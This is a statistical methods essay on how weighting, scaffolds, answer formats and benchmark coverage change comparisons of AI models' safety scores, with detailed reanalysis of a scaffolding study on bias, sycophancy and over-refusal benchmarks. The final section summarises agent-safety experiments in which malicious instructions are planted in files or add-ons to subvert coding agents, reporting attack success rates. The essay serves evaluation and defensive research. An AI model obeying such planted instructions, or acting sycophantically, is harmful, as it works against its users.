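The pooled score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 75 = 79 for model A and 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86 for model B. Model B appears 7 pp safer, although model A is 5 pp safer both with and without tools. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Tools lower safety by 20 pp for either model, and model A had tools in 80% of its runs, compared with 20% for model B. This difference in tool use lowers model A's pooled score by 0.6 × 20 = 12 pp relative to model B's, so the pooled difference is 5 − 12 = −7 pp.

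An auditor counting the unsafe runs in the archive needs the pooled scores, while a company that wants to replace model B with model A without changing its tools needs the 5 pp effect. That effect is the same in both settings, so any choice of weights gives 5 pp. Equal weights, for instance, give scores of 85% and 80%.

The 5 pp is a causal effect only if three conditions hold. First, something other than the model, such as the order in which engineers set up the tests, must have determined which runs had tools. Second, among runs with tools, model A's requests must have been no harder or easier than model B's, and the same must hold among runs without tools. Third, both models must have run in both settings. If model B had never run with tools, we could not learn how model A compares with it there, whatever weights we chose. Poirier and Słoczyński list the general forms of the second and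 third conditions as conditional independence and overlap. Deployment logs may fail all three conditions, for example when a router sends particular requests to one model.

The adjustment would also be wrong if the choice of model determined how often tools were on. Suppose model A's product switches tools on for 80% of requests, model B's product does so for 20%, and the company cannot change either setting. If the company replaces one product with the other, the share of safe runs falls by 7 pp. This pooled difference is the effect of the decision the company faces.

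### Tool use as part of the effect

In another invented test, both models have the same tool available in every run, and each model's output determines whether the scaffold calls it. Both models are unsafe in 10% of the runs that use the tool and in 2% of the rest. Model A calls the tool in 60% of its runs and model B in 20%.

Model A is unsafe in 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8% of runs, and model B in 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. The total effect of using model A instead of model B is therefore an increase of 3.2 percentage points in unsafe runs. If an analyst compares only runs that called the tool, or only runs that did not, the difference is zero.

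A company that will offer the tool and let each model use it freely needs the total effect. The zero effect is relevant to a company that plans to remove the tool or control when the scaffold calls it.

The total effect requires fewer assumptions. If the evaluator sends the same requests to both models and keeps everything else the same, 3.2 pp is the effect of changing the model in that test. The zero also requires the requests to be similar for both models among runs with tool calls, and among runs without tool calls. Giving both models the same requests does not ensure this, because the models may call the tool on different requests.

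Suppose that 20% of requests are risky. Model B calls the tool for exactly those requests, and model A calls it for those and half of the ordinary ones. Both models are unsafe on 2% of ordinary requests, with or without the tool. On risky requests, model A is unsafe 26% of the time and model B 10%. These assumptions give the same percentages as before. Model A is still unsafe in 10% of its runs with tool calls, because a third of those runs involve risky requests (26 ÷ 3 + 2 × 2 ÷ 3 = 10). But when both models call the tool on the same risky request, their unsafe rates differ by 16 pp. The analyst's figure of zero was therefore wrong, while the total effect is still 3.2 pp.

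To measure the direct effect, an evaluator has to force or block the tool call for both models on the same requests. Even without such a test, evaluators should log separately whether a run offered a tool and whether the model called it. They can set weights for the offer, but the call is a mediator because it depends on the model. The same applies to other features of a run. For example, the length of the user's first message can define a setting, but the length of the whole conversation may depend on the model's answers.

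### Average marginal component effects

Political scientists have studied the choice of weights closely because they often use conjoint experiments, in which respondents see pairs of profiles, such as two candidates for office, and choose one from each pair. The researcher randomises the attributes of every profile. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) describes an experiment in which 311 respondents each made six choices. Six of the candidates' attributes had six possible values and two had two, which gives 186,624 possible profiles. The respondents saw only 3,732 profiles, so the researchers could not estimate an effect for each combination.

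They proposed to estimate an average marginal component effect (AMCE) instead. For a candidate's income, it follows from a hypothetical calculation:

1. Take one set of values for the candidate's other attributes and for the opponent. Find the probability that respondents choose the candidate when he is rich and when he is poor, and subtract.
2. Repeat this for every other set of values.
3. Average the differences, weighting each set of values by its probability.

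*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) also defines the AMCE as the change in the probability of choice when one attribute changes, with the other attributes held fixed and then averaged over their joint distribution. This is the average-effect formula from the start of the section, with the joint distribution in place of w. In a safety test, the attribute of interest is the model, and the others are the prompt, answer format, tools and judge.

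When the researcher randomises an attribute independently of all the others, the difference between two group averages is an unbiased estimate of its AMCE, so nobody has to carry out the three steps. An evaluator could likewise draw the model, format and tools at random for each run and compare the average harm of the two models. The weights would then be the probabilities used in the draw.

Hainmueller and colleagues point out that researchers estimate an average marginal component effect (AMCE) whenever they merge groups in an experiment with several factors, even if they don't realise it. Someone who tests two models with and without tools and then reports one number for each model has weighted the two conditions by their shares of the test runs.

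The method also assumes that a respondent's choice does not depend on earlier pairs or on the order of the profiles within a pair. Safety tests can meet the first assumption by starting every run afresh, but a scaffold that stores memories between runs could violate it. Some combinations of attributes may also be impossible. In a study of attitudes to immigrants, Hainmueller and colleagues excluded research scientists with no formal education, and they averaged each effect only over combinations that make sense for both values of the attribute being compared. If model B cannot read images, a comparison of the two models covers only settings without images, and evaluators should report that limit.

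They suggest giving every combination equal weight by default. They also advise researchers to state and justify their weights, and warn that people may give too much weight to combinations that favour the result they want. An evaluator can remove much of that temptation by setting the weights before seeing the results.

### How much the distribution matters

*Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) reviewed political science articles from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% used the default of equal weights. Fewer than 4% of the studies gave a theoretical reason for their choice of distribution.

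In an experiment by Ono and Burden, 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of candidates with thirteen randomised attributes. With equal weights, being a woman changed a candidate's chance of being chosen for Congress by −0.09 percentage points (pp), practically zero. A reanalysis replaced the equal weights with the actual characteristics of members of the 115th Congress. The effect was −1.98 pp with the mix of attributes found among Republican members and +5.69 pp with the mix found among Democrats.

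These figures come from simulated experiments. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the original responses, treated it as the truth, and drew candidates from the new distributions. When they instead reweighted the original responses, pooling presidential and congressional candidates, the estimates were −2.87 pp for the Republican mix and +2.84 pp for the Democratic mix, and both confidence intervals included zero. The reanalysis is therefore stronger evidence of how far weights can move an estimate than of how voters treat women.

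For presidential candidates, the effect was about −2.4 pp with equal weights and similar with the other two distributions. The reason is visible in the formula that de la Cuesta and colleagues give for the gap between the two kinds of AMCE. In simplified form, it is a sum of products,

gap = Σ (interaction with a feature) × (its share in the target − its share in the test).

If gender interacts with none of the other attributes, the first factor is zero and the weights make no difference. The second factor is zero if the test already matches the target. An evaluator can therefore check how much the choice of weights matters by estimating how the model's effect varies across settings.

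The researchers recommend drawing the profiles from the target distribution rather than reweighting later, which makes the estimates less precise. Reweighting gives heavy weight to profiles that are common in the target, and the test may have included few of them. A company that knows how its customers use a chatbot can sample its test settings in the same proportions.

The company often knows only part of this distribution. It may know that 40% of requests involve tools and 30% come from programmers, but not how many requests from programmers involve tools. De la Cuesta and colleagues show that the separate percentages are enough if no interaction involves three or more features. This condition would fail if model A were especially unsafe for programmers, but only when they use tools.

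### An option that wins on average and loses in most cases

The political scientists Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik objected that an AMCE can be positive for a trait even when most voters would reject the candidate who has it, because the average combines the direction of people's preferences with their strength. Suppose that 60 voters in 100 slightly prefer men and 40 strongly prefer women. Being a woman lowers a candidate's chance of a vote by 5 pp among the 60 and raises it by 20 pp among the 40. The AMCE of being a woman is then 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 20 = +5 pp. But a man would beat an otherwise identical woman by 60 votes to 40.

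Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, defend the AMCE as a meaningful way to combine individual preferences. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so the strength of a preference affects how often it decides a vote. In the supplementary materials, they treat the AMCE as an effect on vote shares and a candidate's probability of winning as a separate quantity. In the example, parties that nominated women would gain five points of the vote on average across contests like those in the experiment, but they would not necessarily win more seats.

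The two sides can agree on what the AMCE measures, but they mainly dispute which questions it can answer. The defence of the AMCE works rather well for safety. Suppose that, compared with model B, model A raises harm by 1 pp in nine equally common settings and lowers it by 19 pp in a tenth. Model A is worse in 90% of settings, yet it reduces harm by 1 pp on average. A company that serves all ten settings would therefore have fewer harmful responses with model A, although a customer who uses only one of the nine would be better off with model B.

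Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023), in *Causal quartets*, plot very different patterns of effects that have the same average, but they also give several good reasons for reporting averages. A randomised experiment estimates the average effect without bias but does not show how individual effects vary. Interactions are hard to estimate, and under some reasonable assumptions they need 16 times the sample that a main effect needs. For example, in a balanced test of two models in two settings, the difference between the effects in the two settings has twice the standard error of the average effect. If that difference is also half as large as the average effect, estimating it with the same relative precision takes (2 × 2)² = 16 times the sample.

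These reasons apply fully to trials with human participants but less to tests without them, where an evaluator can run both models on the same request hundreds of times and more runs may cost little.

Subramanian, Kim and Christakis (2018), in *The "average" treatment effect*, go further and argue that the concept should be retired. They describe how the US Air Force measured more than 4,000 pilots in 1950 to design a cockpit for the average man. When one of its researchers checked ten body measurements, no pilot was close to average on all ten. They also compare two imaginary drug trials, one in which 90% of treated patients benefit and one in which only 10% do, and argue that researchers should report this share as well as the average.

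One proposal is to compare how much outcomes vary in the treated group and in the control group. This adds no information beyond the averages when each outcome is labeled safe or unsafe, because the average of such a label determines its variance. An evaluator can instead report the range of effects across settings and the share of settings in which model A does worse.

### What "using model A" covers

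The formula for the average effect treats "model A" as one thing, but a customer may run the model with a short or long system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message), at low or high reasoning effort, and with or without the developer's filter. If these choices change how often the model does harm, "the effect of using model A" has no single value.

*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) uses the example of total cholesterol, which consists mainly of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A trial that lowers patients' total cholesterol may lower either part, so its result doesn't show what lowering total cholesterol does in general. Randomisation doesn't help, because the problem lies in the definition of the treatment. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (Hernán and VanderWeele,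 2011) discusses such treatments, including "prevention of obesity", which people can carry out in many ways. It also considers how hard it is to use the effect estimated in one population for decisions in another.

Suppose model A responds harmfully to 3% of requests at low effort and 9% at high effort, while model B responds harmfully to 6% at its only setting. A laboratory that runs 80% of its tests at low effort finds a rate of 4.2% for model A and calls it 1.8 percentage points safer than model B. A company that runs 80% of its requests at high effort finds 7.8% and calls model A 1.8 percentage points less safe than model B. Both measured correctly, but they will keep disagreeing until they report the effort levels they used.

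*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) adds the treatment version k to the potential outcome, which becomes Y(a, k). Its example is surgery by different surgeons. A researcher can compare specific versions, such as surgery by one particular surgeon against no surgery, or estimate the overall effect, in which each patient has the surgeon they would actually get. A patient who can't choose the surgeon needs the overall effect. So does a health service comparing surgery with radiation, because its best surgeon can't perform every operation.

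Estimating the overall effect from observational data can also require more information. A patient's health plan may influence both whether he has surgery and which surgeon operates. VanderWeele and Hernan show that if the plan affects the outcome only through these two choices, a comparison of named versions does not need data on it, but an estimate of the overall effect may. A customer's subscription could matter in the same way if it influences both the choice of AI model and the level of effort. An analyst who ignored subscriptions would then weight the versions of model A by how often its current subscribers use them, even if the claim concerned everyone.

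It is not always worth naming every detail. Dong notes that broad variables are easier to measure and apply to more cases, so researchers have to decide how much ambiguity they can accept. "Using model A" is precise enough if low and high effort produce nearly the same rate of harm, but if the rates differ as much as in the example, a report should name the effort level or state the mix of levels.

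### One scaffold for both models, or the best for each

A scaffold can be treated as part of the setting, in which case the evaluator uses the same one for both models, or as part of the version, in which case each model has its own. As with shared and separately chosen prompts, these are different estimands. With a shared scaffold k, the effect is

E[Y(a, k)] − E[Y(b, k)].

With a separate scaffold for each model, it is

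E[Y(a, k_a)] − E[Y(b, k_b)],

where a stated rule selects k_a and k_b. An invented example with two scaffolds shows how far they can diverge.

| Scaffold | A: tasks completed | A: harmful runs | B: tasks completed | B: harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4% | 65% | 6% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% | 55% | 7% |

Model A causes 2 percentage points less harm than model B when both use scaffold 1, and 2 points more when both use scaffold 2. If each model runs in the scaffold in which it completes the most tasks, model A uses scaffold 2, model B uses scaffold 1, and model A causes 3 points more harm. That is worse for model A than either comparison in which both models use the same scaffold.

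With a shared scaffold, only the model changes, so the difference between the scores is the model's effect in that scaffold. The result does not depend on how well the evaluator adapts the software to each model. A company that wants to replace the model in its existing software needs this estimand. However, someone has to choose the scaffold, and that choice can favor one model. If the scaffold's designers developed it with model B, model A may fail because of how the scaffold formats a tool call, and few customers would keep using model A with the scaffold unchanged. A failed tool call can also make a model look safe, because the model never gets far enough to do damage.

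The case for testing each model in its own scaffold is that people usually adapt their software to the model they use. A company choosing a whole system needs to compare the systems as they would be used, much as the health service compares surgery and radiation as hospitals provide them. Attackers adapt their software too, so a test with a poorly suited scaffold may understate what they can achieve. The choice also affects headline results. For example, ARC Prize, which runs AI benchmarks, has published two scores for one model in two scaffolds.

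The drawback is that nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the model alone. The 3 pp in the example could be 2 pp from changing the model in scaffold 2 plus 1 pp from moving model B from scaffold 1 to scaffold 2, or −2 pp from changing the model in scaffold 1 plus 5 pp from moving model A to scaffold 2, and both sums are correct. The scaffold plays the same role as the tool calls in the earlier example. If choosing a different model leads a company to change scaffolds, the comparison with separate scaffolds gives the total effect of the model choice, while the comparison with a shared scaffold holds one of its consequences fixed.

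"Best" also needs a definition, because a customer may want the scaffold that completes the most tasks, a safety team the one with the fewest harmful runs, and an attacker the one with the most harmful runs. In the table, model A is 2 pp safer than model B under the safety team's rule and 2 pp less safe under the attacker's.

Whichever rule an evaluator adopts, the search for the best scaffold must be equally thorough for both models, and the evaluator should report how many scaffolds were tried. The search can also produce a good score by luck. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty scaffolds for model A, each on its own set of 100 requests, and the true rate of harmful runs is 5% for every scaffold. The chance that at least one scaffold will show a rate of 1% or less is slightly better than even. Running the selected scaffold again on fresh requests would correct the estimate.

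## Experiments that run the same models in several scaffolds and formats

An evaluator can check whether a comparison between two models holds across scaffolds by running both models in every scaffold on the same items. This crossed, or factorial, design gives the model's effect in each setting separately, so readers who disagree about how to weight the settings can apply their own weights. Gringras used it in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (revised 1 October 2026) to test six models in four configurations on four safety benchmarks.

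The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2, in the versions available in February 2026. Each model answered the items in four ways:

- Direct call: the model receives the item and answers it in a single call.
- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls for up to five rounds. Its tools are a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt.
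- Multi-agent: a second call to the same model criticises the first answer, and the model may then revise it once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the item into sub-questions, separate calls (the "workers") answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

Three of the benchmarks are multiple choice. BBQ (800 items) tests for social stereotypes and TruthfulQA (817 items) for truthfulness. In the sycophancy benchmark (500 items), users express an opinion, and the safe answer does not cater to it. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench. It contains 375 harmless requests that a model should answer and 125 unsafe ones that it should refuse. A judge model labels the responses.

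Gringras ran six models in four configurations on 2,617 items, for a total of 62,808 runs. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, mostly because the wrong model had answered or the response was empty, and analysed the remaining 60,112. Gringras registered the hypotheses, the main outcomes and the equivalence margin before data collection began, but the plan changed in places. Mistral Large 2 and the sycophancy benchmark were added later. The benchmark was added because the items originally registered under that name turned out to test factual knowledge about AI.

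### The average effect of each scaffold

Across all models and items, 75.9% of answers were safe with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with multi-agent and 68.6% with map-reduce. The effects of the three scaffolds relative to direct calls, calculated before rounding, are −0.8, −0.8 and −7.3 percentage points.

The first two effects are statistically significant but very small. To test whether they are too small to matter, Gringras ran an equivalence test with a margin of ±2 pp, the smallest difference that seemed likely to affect a deployment decision. A scaffold passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for its effect lies within the margin. ReAct (−1.2 to −0.3 pp) and multi-agent (−1.4 to −0.3 pp) both passed.

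Both results are averages over four benchmarks, and the separate figures look quite different.

| Change in safe answers from direct call (pp) | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63 | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28 | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48 | +6.68 |

Only four of these twelve effects pass the equivalence test. The multi-agent scaffold passes on average largely because a gain on TruthfulQA offsets a loss on BBQ, and that loss still matters to a company worried about stereotypes. The average also depends on how many items each benchmark has, and BBQ and TruthfulQA supply 62% of them. With equal weight on each benchmark, the effect of map-reduce would be about −5.2 pp instead of −7.3 pp.

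The gain from map-reduce on XSTest and OR-Bench also needs careful interpretation, because three-quarters of the items are harmless requests. A model that never refused would score 75%, slightly above the 74.5% that the six models averaged when called directly. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2's refusal rate on harmless requests improved from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

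The pooled effects also average over models. The multi-agent scaffold lowers Mistral's pooled safety by 3.9 pp and raises Llama's by 3.8 pp. Llama gives 5.9 pp fewer safe answers than Mistral when both are called directly, but 1.8 pp more in the multi-agent scaffold, a lead small enough to be chance. The scaffold is equivalent to a direct call on average across the six models, yet it removes the difference between these two. Equivalence on average therefore does not show that comparisons between models carry over to that scaffold.

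### The sycophancy results as effects of models

Gringras mainly compares scaffolds for a given model. Subtracting one model's results from another's gives the effect of changing the model. The last three rows of the table below are calculated from the published percentages of non-sycophantic answers. A plus sign means that replacing Opus with the other model gives more safe answers.

| | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
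|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| Effect of using GPT-5.2 instead of Opus | −6.5 pp | −5.6 pp | −4.7 pp | +13.6 pp |
| Effect of using Mistral instead of Opus | −16.8 pp | −17.2 pp | −18.4 pp | +1.2 pp |
| Effect of using Llama instead of Opus | −38.0 pp | −36.4 pp | −34.6 pp | −2.4 pp |

GPT-5.2 is more sycophantic than Opus in three configurations and much less sycophantic in the fourth. With equal weights on the four, the average effect is −0.8 pp, which doesn't match the effect in any single configuration. Llama does worse than Opus in all four, but the gap varies from 38 pp to 2.4 pp.

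Few companies would use the four configurations equally. Suppose that a company sends a share w of its requests through map-reduce and the rest by direct call, and that its requests resemble the benchmark. The effect of using GPT-5.2 instead of Opus is then

(1 − w) × (−6.5) + w × 13.6.

The difference is zero when the company uses map-reduce for about 32% of requests (w = 6.5 ÷ 20.1). GPT-5.2's rate of safe answers is 2.5 percentage points lower if the company uses map-reduce for 20% of requests, and 1.5 points higher at 40%.

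The individual differences are less certain than the reversal. A rough calculation that treats the two models' answers as independent gives each difference a margin of about 6 pp. The interval for the direct-call effect of −6.5 pp barely excludes zero, and the intervals for ReAct and multi-agent include it. The map-reduce effect is clearly different from zero, as is the 20.1 pp change between direct call and map-reduce, which has a margin of about 9 pp. The results support saying that GPT-5.2 is less sycophantic than Opus in this map-reduce scaffold, and they give weak evidence of the opposite elsewhere.

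Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions, which are a mediator because each model writes its own. Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions in 50.4% of items, compared with 25.8% for Llama, whose sycophancy fell with map-reduce. Opus's answers were non-sycophantic 18.7% of the time when its sub-questions included such a detail and 46.0% of the time when they did not.

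Removing these details might not fix the problem, because the items on which Opus mentions the user's politics may be the ones on which it would have agreed with the user anyway. Gringras presents the finding as exploratory for this kind of reason. An evaluator could test the explanation by deleting the details from every model's sub-questions before the workers receive them.

### A ranking that depends on a missing benchmark

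When called directly, Gemini has a pooled safety score of 89.6% across three benchmarks, and Opus has 85.2% across four. Gemini appears safer by 4.4 pp, but its score omits sycophancy, the benchmark with by far the lowest scores. Gringras notes the difference in coverage beside the results.

The published figures allow a like-for-like comparison. Sycophancy makes up 500 of Opus's 2,617 items, and Opus gave safe answers to 49.0% of them. Removing these items raises Opus's direct-call score to about 93.8%. The third row below gives the same calculation for the other configurations. Its values may be off by about 0.1 percentage points because the published figures are rounded.

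| Pooled safe answers | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, three benchmarks | 89.6% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 90.4% |
| Opus, four benchmarks | 85.2% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 69.7% |
| Opus, the three shared benchmarks | 93.8% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 78.6% |
| Effect of using Gemini instead of Opus, shared benchmarks | −4.2 pp | −4.4 pp | −2.5 pp | +11.8 pp |

On the shared benchmarks, Opus is ahead in every configuration except map-reduce. Gemini's apparent lead by direct call breaks down as

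89.6 − 85.2 = (89.6 − 93.8) + (93.8 − 85.2) = −4.2 + 8.6 = +4.4.

The −4.2 is the difference between the models, and the 8.6 comes from including sycophancy in Opus's average. Opus also leads on BBQ and TruthfulQA alone, scoring about 95.5% by direct call to Gemini's 93.5%. That gap is small enough that more than half of Opus's lead on the shared three must come from XSTest and OR-Bench.

The ranking also changed between versions of the study. In a policy brief from February 2026, Gringras gave pooled direct-call scores of 86.1% for Opus and 79.2% for Gemini. The October revision excludes 2,000 sycophancy runs recorded under Gemini 3 Pro's name, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered them. Opus went from 6.9 pp ahead of Gemini to 4.4 pp behind. The exclusion may not explain the whole change, since Gringras may also have scored refusals differently in the two versions.

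Leaving those runs out was correct, but it changed the mix of items in one model's average, so any ranking of pooled scores needs to be recalculated on the items that all the models share.

### Multiple choice against open answers

With map-reduce, the workers rarely saw the answer options of a multiple-choice question, so they had to treat it as an open one. Gringras therefore compared the two formats directly in a smaller experiment. Five models answered 220 items in each format, once by direct call and once through a scaffold that shows the complete question to three workers and combines their answers, for a total of 4,400 runs. Gringras fixed the design before the runs but did not include it in the original registration, and treats the results as exploratory.

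Open answers scored higher than multiple choice by 4.8 percentage points (pp) on BBQ, 5.7 pp on TruthfulQA and 19.6 pp on sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge included for comparison, they scored 9.2 pp lower. The direction of the format effect therefore depends on the test.

On the 70 sycophancy items, it also reversed a comparison between models. The last row is again arithmetic.

| Non-sycophantic answers | Multiple choice | Open answers |
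|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| Effect of using GPT-5.2 instead of Opus | +15.0 pp | −15.0 pp |

Of the five models, GPT-5.2 scored highest in multiple choice and Opus scored highest in open answers. With equal weights on the two formats, the average effect of choosing GPT-5.2 over Opus is exactly zero.

Seventy items is a small sample. Opus is 15 pp behind GPT-5.2 on multiple choice here, but it was 6.5 pp ahead by direct call in the main experiment, which used 500 multiple-choice items. The scaffold is unlikely to explain the difference, because the five models together gave 772 correct or safe multiple-choice answers out of 1,100 both with and without it. The particular items probably matter more. It is therefore uncertain which model is ahead on multiple choice, but a 30 pp swing between formats on identical items is harder to attribute to chance.

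The experiment cannot separate the format from the scoring. A program extracted the chosen letter from each multiple-choice answer and compared it with a key. A judge model read each open answer and decided whether it was safe. Only two of the four possible combinations therefore exist in the data:

| | Scored by program | Scored by judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Measured | Not measured |
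| Open answers | Not measured | Measured |

If the judge were lenient on sycophancy, open answers would score higher even if the models behaved identically in both formats. If it were more lenient towards Opus's writing style than GPT-5.2's, that alone could reverse the ranking. But the models may really behave differently in the two formats. Gringras suggests that seeing the agreeable answer among the options might make a model more likely to choose it. Having the judge also score the multiple-choice answers would supply one of the missing combinations of format and scoring method, and show how much of the gap comes from the scoring.

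Until someone does this, the 15 percentage point differences are effects of the model within two complete procedures for asking questions and scoring answers. A company whose customers type free text should give more weight to the second procedure if it trusts the judge.

### What belongs to a scaffold

Gringras traced the answer options through map-reduce and found their markers in 75 of 150 inputs to the step that splits the question, but in only 8 of 423 inputs to the workers. The call that combines the workers' answers did receive the original question with its options.

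One variant of the scaffold included the answer options in every worker prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models ran on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items in this variant. The table converts the published counts to percentages, and its last row is calculated from them.

| Safe answers on 200 items | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 94.5% | 78.5% | 93.0% |
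| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 84.5% | 67.0% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0% | 50.5% | 70.5% |
| Llama 4 | 79.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Effect of using DeepSeek instead of Llama | +2.0 pp | −21.0 pp | −1.0 pp |

Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama. DeepSeek and Llama are almost equally safe when called directly. In the original map-reduce scaffold, DeepSeek is 21 percentage points less safe than Llama, but with the options restored the two are almost level again. Nearly all of that gap came from one detail of how the scaffold passes text to its workers.

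The variant also added an instruction and was a separate run, so the recovered share is not purely the effect of seeing the options. Gringras therefore declines to split the loss between format and reasoning.

Longer reasoning alone does not explain the loss from map-reduce. In a further experiment on 200 items, a prompt that encouraged the models to reason at length without splitting the question changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 percentage points, while map-reduce lowered them by between 5.5 and 30 points.

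The other experiment compared chains of four model calls that differed only in their instructions. On 300 BBQ items, chains with minimal instructions kept accuracy within 4 pp of a direct call. Chains that told the model to review its answer aggressively for bias lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 pp for Opus and 22.0 pp for Mistral. Much of the loss occurred because the models chose "unknown" more often on questions whose passage contains the answer. Using Mistral instead of Opus lowered accuracy by 5.7 pp under minimal instructions and by 27.3 pp under aggressive ones.

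A scaffold combines internal prompts, a way of dividing the task and rules for passing text between calls. "Map-reduce" can refer to many such combinations. Gringras tried a version from LangChain, a widely used software library, in which the workers also see the original question. On 50 BBQ items with DeepSeek, this version lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, compared with 28 for Gringras's own version.

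The system prompt can also interfere with a scaffold. In all ten test cases with GPT-5.2, a benchmark's restrictive system prompt stopped another scaffold, the Recursive Language Model, from working as designed. Anyone who reports that map-reduce makes models less safe should publish the prompts and code, because the estimate applies to the implementation tested.

### How far these results extend

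Gringras built the scaffolds in the main experiment as simple, reasonable defaults. The ReAct version could not search the web or act on anything outside the prompt, and the model called a tool in only about a quarter of the recorded ReAct runs. The finding that ReAct hardly changes the average is therefore weak evidence about agents that browse, send messages or edit files. The tests with commercial and open-source frameworks used 50 items per configuration, too few to settle the question.

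The benchmarks measure bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and excessive refusal. Gringras calls these proxy properties to distinguish them from deliberate deception and from help with weapons or cyberattacks. The study did not test those behaviours, so we can't tell from its data whether they would vary more or less across scaffolds than the proxy properties do.

Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, was also the main tool for building the test software, so the software's prompts and answer-reading rules might favour it. Without Opus, the average effect of map-reduce shrinks from −7.3 to −5.6 pp but remains clearly negative, so the conclusion about that scaffold does not depend on Opus. The comparison between GPT-5.2 and Opus cannot be checked this way because it needs Opus's results. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy items, which might also favour or disadvantage Opus. Gringras calls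 for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

Unreadable answers add a smaller uncertainty. With map-reduce, the scoring program could not extract a choice from 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers, and Gringras counted these as unsafe. Leaving them out reduces the effect of map-reduce on Opus from −14.7 to −10.7 pp on the multiple-choice benchmarks. Counting them as unsafe makes sense if an unreadable answer is a failure for the customer, but it makes the score a poor measure of how willing Opus is to give a biased or sycophantic answer.

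### Experiments with agents that act

Several experiments from 2026 address the first two of these limits. They use scaffolds that people run in practice, such as Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, and they measure what the agent does to files, accounts or messages. Most plant malicious instructions in material the agent reads, then report the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the attack achieves its aim.

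These experiments broadly support the view that a model's safety depends on the scaffold around it. *HarnessRisk* (2026) covers 128 workflows and 14 combinations of model and scaffold, and finds that the safety ranking of models can change substantially between scaffolds. *HarnessSafe* (2026) uses 328 cases in seven scaffolds and concludes that neither the model's name nor the scaffold's is enough to predict how well a combination contains an attack. In *AgentS4D* (2026), the model with the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour still acted unsafely in some runs, and its rate changed with a different scaffold.

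The 328 cases in *AgentS4D* are variations on 76 source tasks, and cases from the same task tend to give similar results. Treating them as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow, so the researchers resampled whole tasks. Tasks with more variations also have more influence on the pooled score, so as a check they ran a second analysis that gave each task equal weight.

Scaffold effects vary widely in size. *ClawSafety* (2026) found that attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 40.0% of cases in the OpenClaw scaffold and 48.6% in the Nanobot scaffold. This difference of 8.6 percentage points is smaller than the 15-point gap in OpenClaw between Sonnet and the next safest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that Sonnet might also be safer than Gemini in Nanobot, but the paper compared scaffolds only for Sonnet. The order could reverse if Gemini were safer in Nanobot than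 in OpenClaw.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports much larger effects. It compares four GPT models on their own and inside five scaffolds designed for scientific work. Under an adaptive attack, GPT-5.5 complied with 2% of harmful requests on its own and 38% to 60% inside the scaffolds. GPT-5.6-Luna complied with 10% on its own and 28% to 66% inside the scaffolds. GPT-5.5 is 8 percentage points safer than GPT-5.6-Luna when each runs on its own, but their ranges inside the scaffolds overlap, so we cannot assume that this difference carries over to any of the five.

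These effects differ in size from those in *Safety Under Scaffolding* partly because the outcomes are different. An adaptive attacker searches for the model's weakest point, whereas a benchmark question gives the model one ordinary chance to fail. The simpler attacks in the same study count as successful if any of three runs succeeds. If the runs are independent, a model that complies 10% of the time would score 27% on that measure, so such figures are not comparable with single-run averages from other papers.

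*SkillHarm* (2026), which tests whether malicious add-ons can subvert coding agents, compares models in their own scaffolds and in a shared one. In the main results, GPT-5.4 ran in Codex and had the highest attack success rate, while Claude Opus 4.7 ran in Claude Code and had the lowest. When both ran in the shared scaffold, OpenCode, GPT-5.4's rate fell in both settings of the test, and Opus's rose sharply in one. Opus remained safer, but the gap narrowed in that setting. Part of the apparent difference between the models therefore came from Codex and Claude Code.

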